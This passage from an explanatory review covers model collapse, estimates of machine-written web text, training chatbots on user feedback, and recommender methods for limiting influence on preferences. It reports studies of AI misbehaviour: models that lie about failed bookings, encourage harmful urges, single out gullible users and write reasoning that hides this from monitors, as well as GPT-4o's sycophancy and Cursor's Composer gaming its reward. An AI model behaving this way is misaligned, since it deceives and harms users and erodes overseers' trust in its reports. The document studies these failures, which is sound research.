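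Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely if developers keep adding real data, improve their filtering and don't throw old data away. In a simple theoretical model, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its diversity. Given the amount of text available, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But total collapse is the last stage, and rare cases can disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare cases and say that its size and speed are unknown. Two of the four researchers, including Schaeffer, also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' study, so the two papers are not independent.

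The theoretical results can also seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the source of the generated data matters. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. Turgeman and Tirer prove that a model can learn the truth even if 99% of every new batch is generated. If we estimate average height and one height in every 1,000 comes from an old model whose average stays 10 cm too high, our estimate will be 0.01 cm too high however many heights we collect. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the generated data come from the latest model, which improves as real data arrive.

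### Filtering what the model learns from

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They often use a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, to discard bad output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the filtered output can improve a model at first, but eventually makes it converge to what the verifier treats as correct.

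In the height example, suppose the true average is 170 cm, but a verifier uses 172 cm as the average and rejects artificial heights that look implausible by that standard. If the first sample of real people averaged 175 cm, filtering moves the model towards 172 cm and so closer to the true average. If the sample averaged 170.5 cm, the same filter eventually moves the model further from the true average. A stricter verifier gets the model to 172 cm faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

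Yi and colleagues trained a model to generate handwritten digits, starting with 500 real images. In each later round, it trained on the 10% of its own images that a verifier judged most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. This was close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images became much worse. But the verifier used for the best version had also been trained on 60,000 real images. Much of the improvement therefore came from real data, which reached the model indirectly through the verifier's selections. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

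In a test on news summaries, the verifier had an even greater advantage because it could compare each generated summary with one written by a person. It kept the best eighth. With this filtering, the language model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without it, the model's score fluctuated around the starting point over 15 rounds and did not collapse.

Work from 2026 also focuses less on whether data are synthetic than on whether anything outside the loop corrects them. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), loops that mostly recycle a model's own output tend to fail, while those that use strict checks or a stable outside reference can succeed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's output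 without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources, but it collapses if instability anywhere upstream can reach it.

People act as verifiers when they decide which generated texts to publish. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeated selection by people's preferences leads a model to produce only what people like most and lose diversity. If years of reading generated text have also changed what people like, the model would be learning from a standard that the output of earlier models helped shape.

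### Estimating machine-written text on the web

These results depend on how much generated text enters real training data, which is difficult to measure. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI generated or modified, but describes the figure as a projection. The estimate also counts pages rather than the amount of text, so the share of text that comes from AI could be much lower. If 74 out of 100 equally long pages were each one-tenth AI-written, 7.4% of the text would come from AI.

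A detector that classifies individual documents can overestimate the share of machine-written text when such text is rare. If 5% of documents are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others, it flags 9.25% of all documents, nearly twice the true share.

Excess-vocabulary methods estimate the share of machine-assisted documents in a collection without classifying each one. They compare how often words favoured by language models appear with the frequency expected from earlier trends. Suppose a word such as "delve" appeared in 1% of scientific abstracts every year before chatbots and now appears in 7%. If no other cause has increased its use, at least 6% of abstracts have had help from a model. The true share is probably higher, because many machine-assisted abstracts won't contain that word. Counting abstracts that contain any of several favoured words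 usually raises this lower bound.

To estimate the share of abstracts that are machine-assisted, an analyst also needs to know how often the word appears in such abstracts. If it appears in 1% of unassisted abstracts and 31% of assisted ones, an overall rate of 7% means that 20% of abstracts are assisted, because the rate has risen by 6 of a possible 30 percentage points. If it appears in only 21% of assisted abstracts, the same overall rate means that 30% are assisted. The analyst can estimate the word's frequency in assisted abstracts by asking a model to rewrite old abstracts and counting how many of the results contain it, but real authors may use other models and instructions, or edit the text afterwards.

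The estimate can rise without any increase in machine assistance, because a new research topic or an ordinary change in fashion may make a word more common. It can also fall while machine assistance spreads, because authors may delete words that have become known as signs of AI and new models may favour different ones. These methods also can't distinguish abstracts written by a model from those in which a model only corrected the grammar.

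### When people adopt the model's words

People may also start using a model's favourite words in their own writing. Suppose that 10% of abstracts are machine-assisted and 31% of these contain one such word, while its rate in the other abstracts has risen from 1% to 3%. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 31% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.8%. An analyst who assumes that unassisted writing hasn't changed will estimate that 16% of abstracts are machine-assisted, instead of 10%. If everyone stopped using models but kept the new habit, even the supposed lower bound would be 2% instead of zero.

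The two causes affect a model's training data differently. An abstract by a person who has picked up a few telltale words may still contain new observations and rare ideas that a generated abstract may lack. Removing every text with those words would discard both kinds of abstract. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates the technical loop, in which models train on generated data, from a social loop, in which people and institutions select machine-made language and pass it on. The social loop can change how a community speaks even if no model is retrained, though the language that persists may later become training data.

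Speech can help separate people's adoption of a model's favoured words from machine-written text, since people usually don't have a chatbot rewrite their sentences mid-conversation. An analyst could compare how often speakers used those words before and after chatbots became common, and do the same for similar words that models don't favour. If the favoured words went from 10 to 15 uses per million words and the comparison words from 10 to 11, the excess increase would be 4 uses per million. Subtracting the increase in the comparison words removes changes that affect both sets, such as a shift towards more formal recordings.

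The recordings have to be of spontaneous speech, because a lecturer may read out a script that a chatbot wrote, which would put machine-written text back into the data. Even in unscripted talk, excess use of certain words doesn't show how people learned them. People may have picked them up from a chatbot, colleagues or articles, or the words may have become fashionable at the same time for some other reason. To isolate the effect of using a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign people to versions that favour different words, then record their conversations with other people weeks later.

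### What people write about AI

A model can also affect its successors through what people write about it. If a chatbot threatens someone, journalists report it and others discuss it, and their articles and posts may enter the training data of later models. Because people wrote this text, filtering out machine-written text would not remove it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion of AI in pretraining data, the general text used for a model's initial training, changes how the model behaves. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data containing different amounts of this discussion. Models that saw extra synthetic documents about AI systems acting against people's intentions behaved noticeably worse in the researchers' tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score, the measure of bad behaviour,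 from 45% to 9%.

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. Because the experiment controlled the pretraining data, it is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

The experiment covers only the last step of the loop, from text about AI to a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues chose how much of each kind of document to add, so the fall from 45% to 9% doesn't show how much real discussion of AI changes a model. The added documents also weren't a reaction to an earlier model's behaviour. To test more of the loop, researchers could train two models on the same real web text, except that in one model's data they would replace the reports and discussion of one well-known AI incident with the same amount of unrelated news. The difference between the two models would show whether the public reaction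 to one system had changed the behaviour of the next.

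## Chatbots trained on their users' feedback

The articles and posts discussed in the previous section reach a model indirectly, as part of a huge collection of text. Developers can also train a chatbot directly on its users' reactions. This costs less than paying people to judge answers, and the company learns what its customers like. But a user's reaction depends on what the user knows and believes, which the chatbot's answers can affect.

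### From a reaction to a reward

Almost any reaction that a product records can serve as a reward. A developer can count a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, or count whether someone keeps talking or comes back the next day. People using programming tools often give this feedback as part of their work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

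RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes similar training for an open-source editor. The software records a rejection if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The reward therefore counts a good suggestion as rejected if a programmer reads it for twelve seconds before accepting it.

A model can earn more reward by giving better answers or by misleading users. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 hotel bookings and the booking software fails on 100 of them. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the bookings that the chatbot reports as successful and 20% of those it reports as failed. An honest chatbot gets 720 + 20 = 740 thumbs-up. If engineers halve the number of failures, it gets 770. If the chatbot instead tells all users that their bookings went through, it gets 800, because they rate it before they arrive at the hotel.

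The lie exploits users' lack of information. A chatbot could also change what they want, for instance by persuading them that the trip was a bad idea. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, whose experiment follows, use "feedback gaming" for exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement and "tampering" for changing people more deeply and lastingly. Both raise the reward, but tampering also affects how the same people will react to later models, so it can distort future training data even after the developer has replaced the chatbot.

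### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback produces manipulation. Because it would have been costly and possibly unethical to try this on real people, they used language models to play the users in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and liked answers that encouraged them.
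- In booking conversations, the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model answered new users in conversations of one or two turns. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, scored the answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers marked good more likely and those marked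 bad less likely. Unlike methods based on side-by-side choices, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings companies get from their users for free.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a fictional pharmacist wanted to sell her pharmacy's medicines to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model told her this wasn't stealing. In the booking setting, the model said failed bookings had succeeded, questioned whether the user should travel, or carried on as if there had been no error. It left out the drawbacks of harmful activities, and more of the simulated users then took them up. It agreed with even the most extreme political views, though it had been fairly sycophantic about politics from the start. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

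Few real people want a therapist to encourage their gambling. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, and users who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small minority of gameable users can be enough to reward a model for treating them differently, as an example with invented scores shows. The 2% of users who are gameable give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 5, and the other 98% give encouragement a 2 and sound advice an 8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.94, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and encourages only the gameable users, earns 8.02. The gain over sound advice for everyone is only 0.08 points, but lower scores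 from the other 98% don't offset it, because their answers haven't changed.

The model could tell users apart by background notes that described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished them, the model could only tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. However, half of the users in these additional tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from such faint clues.

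### Why the safeguards often failed

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in data from ordinary safety training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The model did score better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those results made it look safer than it was for the users it had learned to exploit.

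Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were gameable, any difference disappeared. The test questions don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and filter harmful ones out of the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

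The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, so a developer who counted only lies would have considered it a success. But the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

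The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although the training hadn't included any written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a monitor that searched it for openly harmful intentions would rarely have found any.

### From simulated users to real ones

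The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, as long as the model can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real users reward such answers, or in what circumstances. Some of the settings are deliberately unrealistic, since real booking software doesn't always fail and harmful choices don't reliably make people happier with a chatbot.

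Real feedback is also much sparser. The researchers had a score for every conversation, whereas most people never press a feedback button. If 2% of users are gameable and people rate 1% of their conversations, a million conversations would produce about 200 ratings from gameable users. It is unknown whether that is enough to teach a model to target them.

The simulated users also didn't carry anything over from one round to the next, so the experiment tests how a model adapts to weaknesses people already have, but not whether it permanently changes their judgement. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly.

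Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. Those raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test, on a working product, of training a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions", which users can leave on its messages. The researchers randomly assigned users to a model with none, a moderate amount or a lot of this training, and each model answered at least a million prompts. More training led to more Love Reactions, but the models also began to end conversations unnecessarily, particularly the one with the most training. A warm goodbye may earn a reaction whether or not the chatbot has helped.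 Because users were assigned at random, the test is good evidence that the training increased reactions, but it doesn't show that users were better off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, described in the first section, is the best-known case of user feedback contributing to a harmful change in a chatbot. OpenAI reports that before the release, its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users, generally looked good. The small number of users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new model, according to the company. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and launched the update.

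The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because, like the training, it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well on both, whatever the reason for the approval. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, so the company could learn something from their vague unease that it could not learn from more ratings.

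OpenAI established what it had changed, what its tests had found and that the released model was more sycophantic, but it inferred the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The company's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

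A small change in the weights of the rewards could have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 1 point and raises its score on user ratings by 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery changes the total reward by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so training discourages it. If the main signal's weight falls to 70%, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

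Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the real weights or compares versions of the update that left out one change at a time. Such a comparison could show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. The incident is therefore reasonable evidence that users' reactions can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show that the ratings alone were responsible or that the users themselves had changed.

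OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, the company said it would also give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback, but didn't explain how it would measure this. Long-term ratings also have problems, since dissatisfied users leave, and votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that the standards of those who stay may rise.

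Many users remained very fond of GPT-4o after OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one man began to cry when he learned the company planned to retire the model. But GPT-4o was also controversial for its sycophancy and for real-world harms linked to some conversations. A developer who looked only at how much people liked the model would have had little reason to retire it.

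### A new coding model every five hours

OpenAI took days to release and withdraw its update, but Cursor can collect feedback, retrain its model and release the new version in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to check that the new version hasn't got worse, and releases it.

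This speed means that almost all the training data come from the version Cursor is about to adjust, so the rewards apply to what that model does now. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company published these figures, which are its own, without sample sizes or confidence intervals. The new version also responded to users 10.3% faster, which alone may have made them less dissatisfied.

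The training also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Composer uses tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. If an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a difficult task, then trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. An invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

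In the second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking. This exploit was harder to fix because clarifying questions are useful when instructions are unclear. However, the reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

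Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to go unnoticed in live training than in a simulation, because real users want to get something done and will complain. That is plausible when users can see the failure, but most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. If the model writes code with a security flaw that nobody notices for six months, the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success. Both reported exploits reduced how much work the model did, which a company can easily measure. An exploit that left users satisfied with worse code would be much harder to find.

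Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as its models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. It is also considering training models separately for particular organisations. This could suit each organisation's way of working, but it would also let a model adapt to whatever that organisation's programmers fail to check.

### When users like conversations that may harm them

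Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may never know whether the advice was good, whereas a programmer can eventually find out whether their code works. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could "disempower" people. They define this as giving people false beliefs, leading them to make value judgements that aren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values.

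A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, or a user might hand over decisions in many areas of life.

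According to Anthropic, severe potential was rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At the rate for false beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. Users usually asked for the judgements and scripts they received, and seldom objected to them.

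Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were lower than average if people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Ratings were still higher than average if people seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

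The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as a user complaining that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". People who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more worrying for training. Someone who still believes a false story has no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it, so the developer receives a high rating for a response that was wrong.

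The study can't show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings. People who seek reassurance may give high ratings whatever Claude tells them, and people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. The pattern was similar across topics, so topic is unlikely to explain it. A stronger test would randomly give people either a validating answer or one that helped them think for themselves, then ask them to rate it immediately and again some weeks later. This would be unethical in severe cases, but researchers could do it with minor decisions.

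The automated ratings are another weakness. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation mild and Claude rated it moderate, that would count as agreement, even though the analysis of thumbs-up ratings puts those levels in different groups.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Better models could produce such a trend even if the number of conversations with disempowerment potential stayed the same. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models halve the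 complaints, the total falls to 800, and the same 40 conversations make up 5% of it instead of 4%.

Companies don't usually train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model (another name for the reward models described earlier). Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest. The model didn't favour disempowering answers, as users appeared to, but training a chatbot on its scores wouldn't have taught the chatbot to avoid them either.

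Sharma and colleagues suggest rewarding answers that support people's own judgement, but their test shows how a model could exploit such a reward. The Claude model that judged which answers were disempowering sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice, depending only on whether the answer included a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those verdicts might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

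## Methods for limiting a system's influence on its own data

Changing the reward is only one way to limit a system's influence on the people whose reactions train it. Most of the others come from research on recommender systems, and researchers have tested many of them only on simulated users.

### Showing some items at random

A platform can fill a small share of its recommendations at random, log the probabilities, and train or test its models only on reactions to those recommendations. Every item in that share has the same chance of reaching every user, whatever their tastes, so the reactions need no propensity weighting.

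The loss from showing random items depends on how much worse they are than the usual ones. If people finish 40% of ordinary videos and 10% of random ones, filling 1% of the places at random lowers the overall completion rate to 39.7%, a relative loss of 0.75%. This method also yields little data on each video. At that rate, a platform with 10 million views a day would get 100,000 random views, so each video in a catalogue of 10 million would get one every 100 days on average.

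Platforms often let a model choose which unfamiliar items to try. *PIE* (2023) reports a live test in which the system replaced its usual choices with videos for which its predictions were less certain. This reduced engagement by 0.53% but increased strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%, before counting any benefit from what the system learned. In *Online Matching* (2023), exploring a larger part of a video catalogue reduced engagement by only 0.05%. Purely random videos would probably have reduced engagement more in both cases.

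*From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a similar compromise on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, which adds items to its feed that the system scored highly but did not show. The engineers did not expect random items to be an adequate substitute, and planned to test this by removing the score filter. But the filter uses the system's own scores, so the added items can provide little information about items that the system wrongly scored low.

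Keeping two groups' data and content completely apart, as in some of the test designs described earlier, has the drawback of leaving each group with a smaller catalogue. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a live test in which two groups of viewers had the same recommender, but one could see posts from 10% of creators and the other from 70%. The group with the smaller catalogue opened stories that were new or had rarely been shown only 1.2% less often, but watched them to the end 19.0% less often.

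Random items show what people like now, but not how they came to like it. Suppose the company in the section on logs replaces 5% of its feed with a balanced mixture, which lowers topic A's share from 1 to 0.975. If only the feed influences users, their click rate on topic A still rises from 0.50 to about 0.60, then 0.67, and approaches 0.975 over time. The random items measure each rate correctly, but the company still needs a separate group of users with a different feed throughout to find out whether the feed caused the rise.

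Old data can't replace such a group for long. Keeping the original data protects a language model from collapse, but people's interests also change on their own, so their old clicks become a poor guide to what they want now.

### Penalising predicted changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting a recommender's influence before anyone uses it:

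1. A model learns from past recommendations and choices how users' preferences change. The researchers have to assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody observes preferences directly.
2. The new recommender offers a list of items, and the model simulates the user's choice. The researchers add both to the user's history and repeat the step many times.
3. They compare the predicted preferences with a baseline, such as the user's initial preferences or the preferences that the user would have developed with a random feed.

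To train a recommender that avoids large shifts, they score each item x that the user picks at time t by

r(x, u_t) + r(x, u_0) + r(x, u_t^random).

Here r is how much the user would engage with the item, u_t is the user's predicted preferences, u_0 is their initial preferences, and u_t^random is the preferences a random feed would have led to. An item gets a high total only if the user would also have liked it without the recommender's influence.

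For example, suppose a man initially rates baking videos 2 and music videos 6. If a recommender pushes baking, he comes to rate it 9, whereas with a random feed he would have rated it 4. His three ratings for baking add up to 9 + 2 + 4 = 15. If the recommender shows him music instead, he comes to rate it 7, and with a random feed he would still have rated it 6, so the total for music is 7 + 6 + 6 = 19. A system trained only on eventual engagement would choose baking, because 9 is higher than 7, while the penalised system would choose music, because 19 is higher than 15.

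Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who were easier to predict when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. The table compares a system that maximised immediate engagement with two that planned ahead.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
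| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items that users would not have liked with their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. A company might find that loss hard to accept, although engagement was only 8% lower than with the system that maximised immediate engagement.

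These results used the true rules by which the simulated users changed. When the researchers learned the rules from data instead, they still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they estimated the unpenalised system's total score at 7.17 when it was really 3.36. A company relying on that estimate would have underestimated the problem.

Real users would be harder to model because many things besides a feed change their minds. As in the click-rate example, a log from a single recommender may also vary too little for a model to identify what caused a change. Carroll and colleagues' data came from a mixture of recommenders, which reduces this problem.

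### A budget for influence

A penalty lets a system trade influence for engagement, so enough extra engagement can justify any shift. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit instead. They measure the influence of a system π at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

and allow the system only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

- θ_t is a person's preferences at time t, and E is their expected value.
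- π₀ is the baseline system.
- d is a measure of distance, such as the difference between two click rates.
- B is the total influence allowed over the whole period.
- δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

If only the feed influences users, the gap in click rates between the feed that shows only topic A and the balanced baseline feed is 0.10 after one week, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, a total of 0.524. With limits of B = 0.5 on the total and δ_max = 0.2 on the gap in any one week, the topic A feed stays within both limits for two weeks and exceeds both in the third.

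Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A feed could open a gap of 0.2 in its first week and still comply. Limiting speed would mean restricting Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1). The total also grows for as long as a gap lasts, so a steady gap of 0.01 that harms nobody would use up the budget of 0.5 in 50 weeks.

Averages can also hide influence. If a company applied the formula to all its users together, a feed that pushed half of them towards one political extreme and half towards the other could have a gap of zero. The company would have to apply the formula to each person or group separately, with less data for each estimate. Kanwal and Tran offer the formula as a sketch and have not tested it.

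### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether a system passes. The table gives invented figures for two people's interest in a topic, at the start and a year later.

| Person and topic | Start | Random feed | No app | Proposed feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectant father, prams | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gambler, betting | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

For the father, the proposed feed's gap is 0.60 compared with his initial preferences, 0.30 compared with a random feed and 0.10 compared with no app. For the gambler, the gaps are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, in the same order. If the limit is 0.20, the father's feed passes only when the baseline is no app, and the gambler's passes only when the baseline is his initial preferences.

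Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to measure, but using them means counting all organic change as influence. These preferences may also reflect years of using other apps. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say they wouldn't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

A random feed allows for some organic change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the preferences people develop under a recommender with those they would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect such data, so they use a random feed as an approximation. But a random feed depends on what people upload, so if most new videos are angry, most videos in the feed will be too. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* cites a theoretical result in which showing everyone the same randomly chosen content almost certainly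 polarises them eventually, because people move towards what they already like and away from what they dislike.

Using no app as the baseline comes closest to measuring the system's whole influence, but people who leave one app may spend the time on another. This baseline also treats whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable. The gambler's feed does worst by this standard because it helps him. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people's existing path involves harm such as addiction. For an educational system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, since a student who learns nothing doesn't benefit from the lack of influence.

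They also propose requiring that people endorse the whole course of events afterwards. This would allow welcome influence, but a system that had thoroughly changed someone's values could still meet this requirement, because the person would judge the change by the new values.

### Keeping preferences where they started

If a company does decide to keep someone's preferences close to where they started, always showing the best match is not the way to do it. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1. After each recommendation, the preferences become

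p + η(p · q)q,

rescaled to length 1. The product p · q is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not, and η is the user's sensitivity. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If a system keeps showing someone the same well-liked item, their preferences converge on it, and everyone with roughly similar tastes ends up in the same place.

Their alternative is to mix items whose influences cancel out. Suppose 0° represents pure comedy and 90° pure music, a user's taste is at 45°, and the only videos available are at 15° and 75°. With η = 0.2, a video at 15° moves the user's taste by about 4°, to 41°. Showing only videos at 15° would eventually bring it to 15°. If the system instead chooses between the two videos at random, the user's taste tends to return towards 45°. At 41°, for example, the video at 75° would move it by 4.7° and the one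 at 15° by only 3.9°, so the average movement is back towards 45°.

With many items and dimensions of taste, the algorithm chooses the probabilities so that the mixture reinforces the user's initial preferences more than any other direction. This requires the initial preferences to be the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ. The user's preferences then converge on the starting point if the user becomes less sensitive with each recommendation, but keep moving around it if sensitivity stays the same.

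The method requires a catalogue with suitable items on different sides of the user's taste. It also requires the user's initial preferences. The conditions mentioned earlier for inferring these preferences apply only to exact reactions, not to the noisy reactions of real users.

Another problem is that their model leaves out organic change. If the user in the example took up the piano and became more interested in music, the mixture would keep pulling her back towards comedy. The algorithm would then influence her by preserving her old preferences.

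### Testing whether a system exploits its influence

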